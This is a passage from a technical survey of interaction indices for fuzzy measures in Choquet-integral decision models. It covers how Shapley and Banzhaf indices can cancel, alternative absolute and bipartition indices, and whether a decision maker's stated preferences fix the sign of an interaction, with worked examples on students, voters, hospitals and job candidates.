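| 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 15.2 |

A plain average of the three marks would make the two students tie in both rows. But it also has Shapley values of 1/3 and pair indices of 0, so those numbers alone can't be used to tell it apart from this examiner. The difference appears only in the index of all three subjects together, which is −0.8 for this examiner and 0 for the plain average.

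### Independence in one context and in all of them

Kojadinovic (2003), in *Modeling interaction phenomena using fuzzy measures*, examined how interaction relates to independence. His later account with Fujimoto and Marichal starts from a single context. Two criteria i and j are marginally independent in context T if each adds the same weight to T whether or not the other is present, so that Δij μ(T) = 0.

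Suppose the marginal interaction between i and j is zero in every context. In the empty context, this means that the Möbius transform m satisfies m(ij) = 0. In each context with one criterion k, it means that m(ij) + m(ijk) = 0, so m(ijk) = 0, and the same step works for larger contexts. The Möbius transform is therefore zero on every group that contains both criteria, and no term of the Choquet integral involves both marks. The score is then a sum of two parts, one that ignores the mark on i and one that ignores the mark on j. This is a reasonable definition of independence, and it is much stronger than a zero index, which requires only that the weighted marginal interactions add up to zero.

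For three or more criteria, a zero index rules out only simultaneous interaction, and only on average. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that if adding i does not change the marginal interaction of j and k in some context, then adding j does not change that of i and k, and adding k does not change that of i and j. The three then do not interact simultaneously in that context. But the index can also be zero when they do interact simultaneously. If each criterion alone weighed 0.1 instead of 0 in the four-criteria example, the marginal interaction of any triple would be −0.9 without the fourth criterion and +0.9 with it, and the index would be zero.

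### Why all the pair indices can vanish together

The examiner's three zeros are not a coincidence. Every capacity μ has a dual, defined by

μ*(A) = 1 − μ(N \ A), where N \ A is the group of all criteria outside A.

The dual weight μ*(A) is the amount an option that is good on every criterion loses if it fails on those in A. For this examiner μ* and μ are equal, so a student who is good at only one subject gains 0.2 from it, the same amount that a student who is bad at only one subject loses.

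Replacing a capacity with its dual reverses the sign of every pair's index. To prove this, take a pair i and j and a context T, and let T′ contain all the other criteria that are not in T. The criteria outside T∪ij are then T′, those outside T∪i are T′∪j, those outside T∪j are T′∪i, and those outside T are T′∪ij. Substituting these into the marginal interaction gives

Δij μ*(T) = [1 − μ(T′)] − [1 − μ(T′∪j)] − [1 − μ(T′∪i)] + [1 − μ(T′∪ij)] = −Δij μ(T′).

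The four 1s cancel, leaving the marginal interaction in the opposite context, T′, with its sign reversed. If T has t members, T′ has n − 2 − t. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, so T and T′ get equal weight. The Banzhaf index weights all contexts equally. Averaging over all contexts therefore gives I_ij(μ*) = −I_ij(μ) for both indices. If a capacity equals its own dual, each pair's index equals its own negative, so it is zero.

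The weights of the order-2 Faith-Shap index have the same symmetry, so the index is also zero. The chaining index and the order-2 Shapley–Taylor index weight T and T′ differently. For the examiner, the chaining index is −0.133 for each pair and the Shapley–Taylor index is +0.133.

Majority rule with an odd number of voters is its own dual, because a group wins exactly when the voters outside it lose. With five voters, any two of them face eight contexts, one for each way the other three can vote. The two are complements in the three contexts where exactly one of the others votes yes, and substitutes in the three where exactly two do. Their marginal interaction is 0 in the remaining two contexts.

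Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2024), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, find a similar cancellation in the apex game. In this game, one large party wins with any partner, and the small parties win without it only if they all unite. The game also equals its own dual. With three small parties, the large party and a small one are complements (+1) when nobody else has joined and substitutes (−1) when the other two small parties have. The pair's index is 0, although a party leader would probably want to distinguish these two situations most.

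The Shapley index can also vanish without this symmetry. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) notes that every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 0 under a rule that requires at least k of n features, which here are voters. Two voters are complements if exactly k − 2 others vote yes and substitutes if exactly k − 1 others do. The index gives these two cases equal weight, so they cancel for every threshold k from 2 to n − 1.

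On a board of nine that needs six votes, for example, two members are complements in 35 of the 128 contexts and substitutes in 21. The Banzhaf index is 14/128, or about +0.11, but the Shapley index is still 0. The paper's formula would give a Banzhaf index of zero here because it has the sign changing at 2k = n + 3, but counting the contexts shows that the sign changes at 2k = n + 1.

### Reporting particular contexts

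One remedy is to report the marginal interaction in a chosen context. Fujimoto and colleagues call the Möbius transform the internal interaction index because it uses only the context with no other criteria, and the co-Möbius transform the external interaction index because it uses only the context with all the others. For the examiner, these indices are +0.4 and −0.4, so reporting both shows the change of sign.

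Each index follows from adding one axiom to those for the whole class of averages. The internal interaction axiom requires a group's index to stay the same when all other criteria are deleted. The external interaction axiom requires it to equal the group's index in a game where all other criteria are always present. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that a similar axiom can be written for any other context, so the axioms describe the choice of context but don't justify it.

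The reason for favoring one index over the other has to come from the decision being made. The external index should matter more to an employer choosing from a shortlist of candidates who are strong on nearly every criterion, while the internal index should matter more to one screening mostly weak applications. The internal index of a pair under the dual measure μ* is the negative of its external index under μ.

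Both can miss interactions in between, such as the −0.6 with one other criterion present in the four-criteria example. Reporting the lowest and highest marginal interaction over all contexts would show them. The range is −0.6 to +0.6 in that example and −0.4 to +0.4 for the examiner, while in a 2-additive capacity the lowest and highest values are equal. However, each end of the range may come from only one context, possibly one that rarely occurs.

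### Averaging sizes instead of signed values

Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interaction indices for multichoice games*, prevent cancellation by removing the signs before averaging. For an ordinary capacity, their absolute interaction index of a pair is

Σ (n − t − 2)! t! / (n − 1)! · |Δij μ(T)|, over all contexts T.

The absolute index uses the same weights as the Shapley interaction index. These weights are all positive, so the absolute index is zero only if the marginal interaction is zero in every context. Unlike a zero Shapley index, a zero absolute index therefore means that the two criteria are independent. The next table compares the measures for one pair of criteria.

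| | Plain average of three marks | Examiner with 0.2, 0.8 and 1 | Majority of three | Four-criteria example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.133 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Internal index | 0 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.6 |
| External index | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Range | 0 | −0.4 to +0.4 | −1 to +1 | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Absolute index | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.533 |

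Ridaoui and colleagues developed the index for criteria with several levels, where cancellation can occur even with two criteria. In their example, engineers rate a system on latency and quality, each from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met). Their overall satisfaction is as follows.

| | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latency 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latency 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

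At the lower levels the engineers are intolerant, since a criterion at level 1 is worth nothing unless the other has reached level 1 too. The marginal interaction of a step from 0 to 1 on both criteria is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. At the upper levels they are tolerant, because one criterion at level 2 is enough if the other is at least at level 1. The marginal interaction of a step from 1 to 2 on both is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. The two remaining combinations of steps give 0. The signed index adds these four numbers to get 0, while the absolute index adds their absolute values to get 2.

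The absolute index, however, is not linear. Suppose one employer requires two languages and another is satisfied with either. The absolute index of the two languages is 1 for each employer. Averaging the employers' capacities gives each language a weight of 0.5 and both together a weight of 1, so the averaged capacity is additive and its absolute index is 0, not 1 as linearity would require. The signed index is linear, with values of +1 for the first employer, −1 for the second and 0 for the averaged capacity.

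Ridaoui and colleagues therefore keep additivity only for games whose Möbius transform is never negative. In these games no marginal interaction is negative, so nothing can cancel. Another axiom extends the index to all other games by requiring that a group have the same index in two games if its marginal interactions have the same absolute values in both. The remaining axioms fix the weights. Kojadinovic (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of the amount of interaction*, had already looked for axioms for the amount of interaction among criteria or players, as distinct from its direction.

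The absolute index does not show whether two criteria are complements or substitutes. Taking absolute values also keeps errors in the weights from cancelling. If an analyst estimates an additive capacity with small random errors, the signed index will be slightly above or below zero, but the absolute index will always be above zero.

### Comparing a group with its parts

The sign of an averaging index is hard to interpret for groups of three or more, even when no positive and negative values cancel out. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio compare three voting rules for a committee whose fourth member has no influence.

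| Votes needed from the three other members | Shapley interaction index of the three | Average over splits of the three |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +1 | +1 |
| Any two | −2 | 0 |
| Any one | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley interaction index for three members is +1 both when all three are needed to win and when each can win alone. This is consistent with the index's definition as a change in pair interactions, but it means the index can't be used to determine whether the three have reason to cooperate.

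The last column uses Aleandri and Dall'Aglio's coopetition index, which measures the balance between cooperation and competition. To calculate it, they split the group into two parts in every possible way, find the marginal interaction of the two parts in each context, and average over splits and contexts. The index always lies between plus and minus the value the group would have if it merged into one player.

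Jian-Zhang Wu and Gleb Beliakov developed a similar approach for capacities in *Probabilistic bipartition interaction index of multiple decision criteria* (2019). They object that an averaging index of the full set can be negative even for a strictly superadditive capacity, in which any group weighs more than the combined weights of the parts in any split. Suppose there are three criteria, where each weighs 0.1 alone, each pair weighs 0.6 and all three together weigh 1. Splitting the full set in two always loses 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, yet its interaction index is 1 − 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = −0.5. Their bipartition index uses the marginal interaction between two parts instead of that of the whole group, averages it over the splits, and gives +0.3.

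They also use two simpler indices that leave out all criteria outside the group. Wu and Beliakov (2023), in *Some ideas about graphic representations of discrete fuzzy measures*, define the nonadditivity index of a group A with a members as

n(A) = μ(A) − 1/(2ᵃ⁻¹ − 1) · Σ μ(C), over all non-empty groups C inside A other than A itself.

There are 2ᵃ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split A into two non-empty parts, and each smaller group belongs to exactly one of these splits. So n(A) is the average of μ(A) minus the weights of the two parts. The nonmodularity index uses only the splits that separate one criterion from the rest:

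d(A) = μ(A) − (1/a) · Σ [μ(i) + μ(A \ i)], over all criteria i in A.

The two indices are equal for pairs and triples, because every split separates one criterion from the rest, but they can differ for larger groups. In the four-criteria example, four splits of the full set separate one criterion from three and give 1 − 0 − 0.6 = +0.4, while three splits separate two from two and give 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The nonadditivity index is the average of all seven splits, +0.143, and the nonmodularity index is the average of the first four, +0.4.

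Superadditivity concerns only groups that share no members. Supermodularity also covers overlapping groups. It requires μ(A∪B) + μ(A∩B) to be at least μ(A) + μ(B), where A∩B contains the criteria in both groups. *Nonmodularity index for capacity identifying with multiple criteria preference information* calls nonmodularity the more general concept for this reason, and adds up the amounts of both kinds to describe a whole capacity. Wu, Zhang and Beliakov (2024) give axioms for the two indices and define a family that includes both.

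*Nonadditivity Index Based Quasi-Random Generation of Capacities* (2020) explains that the nonadditivity index lies between −1 and +1 for groups of every size, so one can compare a pair with a group of five. The index of a group A is +1 only if a set of criteria must contain all of A to have any weight, and −1 only if any member of A is enough for the full weight of 1. In the paper's example, a car buyer expresses preferences by giving the group of price, safety and maintenance cost an index between 0.5 and 0.75.

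The nonadditivity index does not satisfy the dummy axiom. If a criterion that never adds anything joins a pair, two of the three ways to split the triple still separate the original pair, so the triple's index is two thirds of the pair's index instead of zero. This is reasonable for a measure of how well a group holds together, but not for a measure of the joint effect of all three criteria.

None of this solves the original problem for pairs. In *Comprehensive nonmodularity and interaction indices for decision analysis*, Wu and Beliakov (2021) find that the averaging, bipartition and nonmodularity families have the same roots for single criteria and pairs. A pair can be split in only one way, so its Shapley-weighted bipartition index is the Shapley interaction index. The duality proof also works with two parts of a group in place of i and j, so Aleandri and Dall'Aglio's index is zero for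 every group of voters, not only pairs, under majority rule with an odd number of voters.

The nonadditivity index of a pair avoids cancellation only because it equals the internal index, which leaves out every context where other criteria are present. If each of three criteria weighs 0.4 alone, any two weigh 0.8 together and all three weigh 1, the nonadditivity index of each pair is 0, although the pair's marginal interaction with the third criterion present is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.2.

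The difference matters when an analyst sets an index to zero to impose independence. Beliakov, Boswell and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of dependent criteria in multicriteria decision making problems*, consider the choice of a land combat vehicle for the Australian military. The criteria fall into four groups, one of which is mobility, and the decision makers regard the criteria within each group as independent. The paper suggests that an analyst could impose this by setting either the interaction indices or the nonadditivity indices within each group to zero.

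Setting all the nonadditivity indices within a group to zero makes the weights inside it additive, but setting a Shapley index to zero may not. The examiner's subjects 1 and 2 have a Shapley index of zero, yet they weigh 0.2 each and 0.8 together.

### When nothing cancels

Defenders of the averaging indices can reply that cancellation requires both positive and negative marginal interactions, and many capacities do not have both. In a supermodular capacity, a criterion adds at least as much weight to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it, so no pair has a negative marginal interaction. In a submodular capacity, the inequality is reversed, so no pair has a positive one. In both cases, a pair's index is a sum of marginal interactions with positive weights, so it can be zero only if every marginal interaction is zero and the pair is independent in every context. For these capacities,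 the absolute index is the absolute value of the Shapley index.

Wu and Beliakov's 2023 paper illustrates the two cases with a supermodular capacity on four criteria and its dual, which is submodular. For every group of two or more criteria, the nonadditivity and nonmodularity indices are positive under the supermodular capacity and negative under its dual.

Superadditivity is not enough for this reply. The examiner's capacity is superadditive, since any two subjects together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights, and the weight of all three equals the weight of any one plus the joint weight of the other two. Beliakov and colleagues report that the criteria of such a capacity are commonly interpreted as "nonsubstitutive". But any two of the examiner's subjects are substitutes when the third is present.

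The reply also applies to 2-additive capacities, because a pair's marginal interaction is then the same in every context. Positive and negative interactions cannot cancel in their indices, but only because the model does not allow a pair's interaction to change sign. No 2-additive capacity can represent the examiner's preferences, so fitting one would remove the interaction instead of revealing it.

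A more practical defence is that people can't read much more than one number per pair. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, each with 256 contexts, for a total of 11,520 marginal interactions. The vehicle problem has 17 criteria, so even one index per pair makes a long list of 136, and a full capacity would need 131,070 weights. Beliakov and colleagues conclude that neither people nor computational models can feasibly evaluate all the dependencies.

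Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, face a similar choice when they measure the importance of single criteria. For example, comfort rises with temperature up to about 23 °C and falls above it, so the average effect of temperature may be close to zero even though temperature matters. They recommend both a signed index, which gives the overall trend, and an absolute index, which gives the amount of variation.

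The same compromise works for pairs and only doubles the number of values to read. If the absolute index equals the size of the Shapley index, the marginal interaction never changes sign. The two values are 0.4 and 0 for the examiner, and 0.533 and 0.133 in the four-criteria example, so it is worth looking at the separate contexts before calling the first pair independent or the second mild complements.

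## The objection that preferences rarely fix the sign

An interaction index summarises a capacity, which in practice an analyst has to infer from a decision maker's preferences. Many capacities usually fit the same preferences. Brice Mayag, Denis Bouyssou and Paul Alain Kaldjob Kaldjob, of Paris-Dauphine University, object that these capacities often give opposite signs for the same pair of criteria. Whether the two criteria count as complements or substitutes then depends on which capacity the analyst picks.

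### A dean's two preferences

*Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model* (Mayag and Bouyssou, 2019) begins with a dean who assesses students using Labreuche's two rules. One rule favours language over statistics for students who are good at mathematics, and the other favours statistics over language for those who are bad at it. Four new students have the following marks out of 20.

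| Subject | Student a | Student b | Student c | Student d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (M) | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Statistics (S) | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Language (L) | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The dean prefers b to a, and c to d. As with Marichal's four students, no weighted sum can represent both preferences.

The Choquet integral turns each preference into an inequality. Student a scores 7 + 6μ(MS) + 3μ(M) and student b scores 9 + 2μ(MS) + 5μ(M), so b beats a if 2μ(MS) < 1 + μ(M). Student c scores 6 + μ(SL) + 6μ(S) and student d scores 6 + 3μ(SL) + 2μ(S), so c beats d if 2μ(S) > μ(SL). Any capacity that meets these two conditions fits both preferences.

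Mayag and Bouyssou list nine 2-additive capacities that do. Here are five of them, with the interaction index of each pair.

| Capacity | Weights of M, S, L | Weights of MS, ML, SL | Index of M and S | Index of M and L | Index of S and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.25 | +0.1 | +0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.685, 0.73, 0.315 | 0.785, 1, 0.945 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 1, 0.75 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
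| 4 | 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.485, 0.455, 0.32 | 0.68, 0.795, 0.785 | −0.26 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The index changes sign across the nine capacities for all three pairs. The most awkward case is mathematics and statistics, because the dean's rules are usually explained by an overlap between these subjects, which should make the index negative. It is negative in most of the capacities, but in capacity 1 the two subjects are mild complements. The dean's preferences limit μ(MS) from above and μ(S) from below, which favours a negative value of μ(MS) − μ(M) − μ(S). But the lower limit on μ(S) is only half of μ(SL), which can be close to zero. Across all 2-additive capacities that fit the preferences, the index of mathematics and statistics can take any value between −1 and +0.5, so the problem is worse than the nine capacities suggest.

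Mayag and Bouyssou conclude that the two preferences imply only that the three indices are not all zero. But they also imply that mathematics must always have a higher index with language than with statistics. Adding b's lead over a to c's lead over d cancels everything in the 2-additive scores except 2(I_ML − I_MS), which is positive because both leads are positive. The preferences still don't fix the sign of either index.

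### Necessary and possible interaction

Mayag and Bouyssou call a positive interaction between two criteria *necessary* if the index is positive for every capacity that fits the stated preferences, and *possible* if it is positive for at least one. They define both terms the same way for negative and zero interaction. The terms come from a family of methods that look for preferences shared by all the models compatible with a decision maker's answers. In the dean's case, positive, zero and negative interaction are all possible for every pair, so none is necessary. Mayag and Bouyssou consider an interaction meaningless if it is possible but not necessary, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of capacity.

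Zero interaction is never necessary if the decision maker has stated only strict preferences. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria*, prove this by blending a capacity that represents the preferences with the rule that scores each alternative by its worst mark. That rule has a positive index for every pair and every larger group of criteria, so any index that was zero becomes positive. If that rule's weight in the blend is small enough, no strict preference changes.

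One of the nine capacities for the dean has an index of 0 for mathematics and statistics, and gives a, b, c and d scores of 8.5, 9.5, 7.75 and 7.25. Combining it with the worst mark, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2, changes the scores to 8.2, 9.4, 7.4 and 7.0 and the index to +0.1. The dean's preferences still hold, so strict preferences alone are not enough to conclude that two criteria are independent.

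### Ranking groups does not fix the gaps between them

The dean gave only two answers, but more answers would not solve the problem if they came from one common type of question, which compares *binary alternatives*. These are the imaginary options that define the weights of groups, such as a candidate who knows French and German but is unremarkable otherwise. Preferring one binary alternative to another just means that one group weighs more than another.

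Mayag and Bouyssou consider binary alternatives that are good on at most two criteria. They prove that if a 2-additive capacity fits a set of strict preferences among these alternatives, then some 2-additive capacity fits the same preferences with a positive interaction index for every pair of criteria.

The proof constructs the capacity by placing the options on levels. Suppose there are three criteria, and a decision maker prefers an option good on criteria 2 and 3 to one good on 2 alone and to one good on 1 and 2. The neutral option goes on level 0. Every other option goes on the lowest level above all the options it beats, either by a stated preference or because it is good on the same criteria and at least one more. The options good on a single criterion are then on level 1, those good on 1 and 2 or on 1 and 3 are on level 2, and the one good on 2 and 3 is on level 3.

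Each level gets 2n times the weight of the level below, where n is the number of criteria. Here the raw weights are 6 for each single criterion, 36 for the pairs 12 and 13, and 216 for the pair 23. In a 2-additive capacity on three criteria, the whole set weighs the sum of the pairs minus the sum of the single criteria, or 288 − 18 = 270. Dividing every weight by 270 gives the whole set a weight of 1. The index is then 24/270, or +0.09, for the pairs 12 and 13, and 204/270, or +0.76, for the pair 23.

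This works for any strict preferences of this kind because a pair is at least one level above both of its members. Its weight is therefore at least 2n times that of the heavier member, which is more than the two members' combined weight. The decision maker's answers determine only the order of the weights, so the gaps between them can be made large enough for every pair to outweigh its two members combined.

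Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2020), in *Necessary and Possible Interaction Between Criteria in a General Choquet Integral Model*, extend the theorem to capacities that need not be 2-additive and to binary alternatives that are good on any number of criteria. Strict preferences among these alternatives fit some capacity exactly when the preferences, combined with the rule that being good on more criteria is never worse, contain no cycle. In that case, they also fit a capacity for which every group of two or more criteria has a positive interaction index.

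The paper's example has four criteria and three stated preferences: 23 over 1, 234 over 123, and 2 over 13. One capacity that fits these preferences puts the groups on seven levels above zero, each with eight times the weight of the one below. Every pair then has a Shapley interaction index between 0.29 and 0.35. These values are close to 1/3, the index of every pair when only the lowest of the four marks counts, because no group short of the full set weighs more than 1/8. An option therefore scores low unless it is good on all four criteria. Few decision makers think like this, so an analyst might well reject the capacity as implausible, but the stated preferences don't exclude it.

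The 2020 paper leaves open whether one can also make all the indices negative, but for pairs one can. Suppose the full set has weight 1 and every other non-empty group has a weight just below 1, in whatever order the preferences require. The marginal interaction of any pair in the empty context is then about 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In every other context it is close to zero, because all four weights are nearly equal, so the index is negative for every pair. This time the capacity resembles the rule that scores everyone by their best mark.

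So if the capacity is not required to be 2-additive, strict preferences among binary alternatives never fix the sign of any pair's index, even if the decision maker ranks every group of criteria. The same is true of the Banzhaf interaction index, because the first construction makes the marginal interaction positive in every context, and the second makes it clearly negative in one context and negligible in the others.

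### Indifference can settle the sign

Indifference is more informative than strict preference because it gives an equation between weights rather than an inequality. Suppose an employer is indifferent between a candidate who speaks French and German and one who speaks only French, but prefers a candidate who speaks only German to one who speaks neither. Then French and German together have the same weight as French alone, so μ(FG) = μ(F), and German alone has positive weight, so μ(G) > 0. In a 2-additive capacity, the interaction index is μ(FG) − μ(F) − μ(G) = −μ(G), which is negative.

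Mayag and Bouyssou prove that, for binary alternatives and 2-additive capacities, the interaction between two criteria is necessarily negative if and only if the decision maker's preferences imply that one criterion adds nothing to the other, although it is worth something alone. The decision maker need not state either fact directly, since both can follow from a chain of other answers.

Two of their examples differ by a single answer. Both have three criteria and a decision maker who prefers 23 to both 2 and 12, and is indifferent between 12 and 1. In the first example, criterion 2 alone can have zero weight, which makes the index of 1 and 2 zero. In the second, the decision maker also prefers an option good on criterion 2 alone to the neutral option, so the index of 1 and 2 must be negative. The indices of the other two pairs can still both be positive.

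Apart from the question of signs, the 2-additive model can represent only some combinations of indifferences. Suppose that i adds nothing to j, so μ(ij) = μ(j), and that k adds nothing to i, so μ(ik) = μ(i). In a 2-additive capacity, the weight of the three together is μ(ij) + μ(ik) + μ(jk) − μ(i) − μ(j) − μ(k), which here equals μ(jk) − μ(k). Adding a criterion never lowers the weight, so this cannot be less than μ(jk), and μ(k) must be zero. No 2-additive capacity therefore fits a decision maker who has both indifferences and also gives k some weight on its own.

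Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues' 2022 paper covers indifference without requiring 2-additivity. Some capacity again fits whenever the preferences contain no cycles. If the decision maker is also never indifferent between the option that is good on every criterion and one that is good on all but one, some fitting capacity has a positive index for every group of two or more criteria.

The proof depends on this condition. The weight of the full set enters every index with a positive sign. If no other group has to tie with the full set, one can shrink all the other weights proportionally, which preserves their order, until the full set outweighs everything that enters with a negative sign. A tie with the full set would prevent this. The paper's abstract omits the condition and states that a negative interaction is never necessary, but with only two criteria, French and German, the indifferent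 employer's preferences are a counterexample.

Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues conjecture that the condition is also necessary, but they prove this only for up to five criteria. With three criteria, if criterion 3 adds nothing to 1 and 2 together, then μ(123) = μ(12), and the marginal interaction of 2 and 3 when 1 is present is μ(1) − μ(13), which is never positive. This interaction also equals the index of 2 and 3 plus half the index of all three criteria, so these two indices cannot both be positive.

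The proofs for four and five criteria follow the same pattern. The marginal interaction of a pair when all other criteria are present is a weighted sum of the indices of all groups that contain the pair. The weights are 1 for the pair itself, 1/2 for groups with one extra member, 1/6 for groups with two and 0 for groups with three. These are the Bernoulli numbers again, with +1/2 in place of −1/2. With six criteria, the weight for the full set is the next Bernoulli number, −1/30. The sum can then be negative even if every index is positive, so this argument fails. The paper gives neither a proof nor a counterexample for six or more criteria, though it notes that most decision problems have fewer.

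### A test for any set of preferences

Outside the binary setting there is no simple condition to check, but an analyst can test each pair of criteria by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It applies here because the score of any option with known marks and every interaction index are linear in the weights. Mayag and Bouyssou's procedure has three steps.

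1. Look for weights that respect every stated preference, allowing each one to fail by some amount, and minimise the total of these amounts. If the minimum is above zero, no capacity in the model fits.
2. Require every stated preference to hold, and maximise the smallest lead that any preferred option has over its rival. If the largest possible value is zero, the model can reproduce some strict preferences only as ties, so again no capacity fits.
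3. To test whether a negative interaction is necessary, add the constraint that the index is zero or positive, and maximise the smallest lead again. If no solution exists, or the best lead is zero, the interaction is necessarily negative. If the best lead is above zero, it is not.

The test for a necessary positive interaction is the same with the constraint reversed. One could save a step by requiring every lead to exceed some small fixed number. Mayag and Bouyssou avoid this because a failure could mean either that no capacity fits or that the number was too large.

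For the dean, the smallest lead can reach 1 mark if mathematics and statistics have a zero or negative index, and 0.67 marks if they have a zero or positive one. Both leads are positive, so neither sign is necessary. Reporting only that result would omit the fact that the dean's preferences fit substitutes better than complements.

The programme stays small with a 2-additive capacity. An unrestricted capacity on ten criteria gives it 1,022 unknown weights and 5,110 constraints just to ensure that no weight falls when a criterion joins a group. With twelve criteria, these numbers rise to 4,094 and 24,564. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues consider this manageable for an ordinary solver.

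### Hospitals and job candidates

Mayag and Bouyssou apply their results to a real ranking of French hospitals for weight-loss surgery, which Mayag had built with a 2-additive capacity in 2016. The criteria were activity (the number of operations a year), reputation (the share of patients who come from other parts of France), average length of stay, and technicality (the share of operations that use modern techniques). The ranking rested on five judgements about binary alternatives:

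- Activity and length of stay together are better than reputation and technicality together.
- Activity alone is better than reputation and length of stay together.
- Activity alone is exactly as good as activity and length of stay together.
- Technicality alone is better than reputation alone.
- Activity and technicality together are better than length of stay and technicality together.

In 2016, Mayag chose a capacity that gave activity and reputation an index of +0.7, and activity and length of stay an index of −0.1. Mayag therefore called the first pair complementary and the second redundant. Mayag and Bouyssou find that the negative interaction is not necessary, and conclude that both interactions are only possible.

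Even a weighted sum, which has no interaction between criteria, fits all five judgements if the weights are 0.6 for activity, 0.1 for reputation, 0 for length of stay and 0.3 for technicality.

Of the two reported interactions, however, the negative one has better support. Since length of stay adds nothing to activity, the index of those two criteria is minus the weight of length of stay, so it must be zero or negative. An expert who includes length of stay among four criteria presumably thinks that it matters, and one more judgement to that effect would have made the index necessarily negative. The +0.7 for activity and reputation has no such support. All five judgements still hold, with no interaction between activity and reputation, if length of stay has a weight of 0.05 and an index of −0.05 with activity and the other weights in the sum stay the same.

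Mayag, in *A clear and robust interpretation of interactions between criteria*, recommends trying an additive model before discussing interactions. Suppose the dean had preferred both a to b and c to d, so that statistics mattered more in both cases. A weighted sum can represent these preferences, but so can a 2-additive capacity with interaction indices of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.5. An analyst who started with the Choquet integral could report three interactions that the dean's answers do not require.

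The 2022 paper illustrates the test for unrestricted capacities with an example of a manager hiring a young employee. The manager marks candidates out of 10 and makes three comparisons. She prefers Charles to Bernard, prefers Germaine to Arthur, and is indifferent between Charles and Irene.

| Candidate | Degree | Experience | Age | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Bernard | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
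| Charles | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Germaine | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Irene | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The second step of the test finds a fitting capacity with a smallest lead of 3.8 points. Degree, experience and age have a joint index of −0.5 in this capacity. The third step requires the joint index to be zero or positive, and the best lead is still 3.8, so the negative interaction is not necessary.

Lowering the weight of degree, age and interview together from 1 to 0.4, and raising the weights of degree with interview and of age with interview from 0 to 0.4, changes only Bernard's score, from 3 to 4.6. The smallest lead remains 3.8, but the joint index becomes +0.2. In the dean's case, the lead was larger with one sign than with the other, but here it is the same with both. A weighted sum also fits the manager's answers, with weights of 0.1 for degree, 0.8 for experience, 0.1 for age and 0 for the interview.

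### Questions that do fix the sign

Binary alternatives are a narrow class, and Mayag and Bouyssou warn against generalising from them. They credit Patrice Perny with a two-criteria example where intermediate marks determine the sign of the index. In it, a decision maker prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The balanced option has a Choquet score of 0.5, so each criterion alone must weigh more than 0.5. Together they weigh 1, which is less than the sum of their separate weights, so the index must be negative.

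If (0.5, 0.5) instead beats both lopsided options, each criterion weighs less than 0.5 and the index must be positive. With two criteria and marks between the extremes, necessary positive interactions are therefore as easy to produce as necessary negative ones. The asymmetry in the theorems comes from the binary setting and the method of proof. Mayag and Bouyssou find it puzzling and do not suggest that it holds elsewhere.

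With more than two criteria, if all the other marks are zero, the answers to Perny's question determine only the sign of the marginal interaction in the empty context. For a 2-additive capacity, this is also the sign of the index. For other capacities, the index depends on other contexts too, so the analyst would have to repeat the question with other criteria present.

A continuous range of options removes the ambiguity. Suppose marks on all criteria share a common scale from 0 to 1. For any group of criteria, the decision maker can look for the mark x at which an option with x on every criterion is as good as an option with 1 on each criterion in the group and 0 on the rest. The first option's overall score is x and the second's is the group's weight, so the weight must be x. One such comparison for each group determines the whole capacity.

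Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, proves a harder version that does not assume marks on different criteria are comparable, so the common scale must be derived from the preferences. He shows that for two criteria the preferences determine the capacity uniquely under certain conditions. One is that there is a third option between any two that differ in value. Another is that if one level of a criterion makes an option better than some target and another level makes it worse, some level makes it exactly as good.

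*Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2016) extends the result to any number of criteria. If the criteria fall into blocks that do not interact with one another, however, the capacity is unique only up to a separate rescaling of each block. In the extreme case of a weighted sum, every criterion is its own block, and one can double a criterion's weight and halve its scale without changing any preference. Rescaling multiplies the Möbius transform of every group within a block by the same positive number, so it does not change the sign of any interaction index, and the indices of pairs from different blocks stay at zero.

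The theorem also assumes that the levels of interacting criteria overlap enough. If the worst level of one criterion were more satisfying than the best level of another, nobody could observe how the decision maker trades them off when the second is more satisfying, and the capacity would not be unique.

Mayag and Bouyssou accept that a continuous set of options solves the problem, but reply that real decision makers compare a limited number of options. Timonin (2018) agrees with them about the consequences, writing in *Choquet integral in decision analysis* that without a unique capacity, qualitative conclusions based on the indices "become meaningless", even if the model still predicts well.

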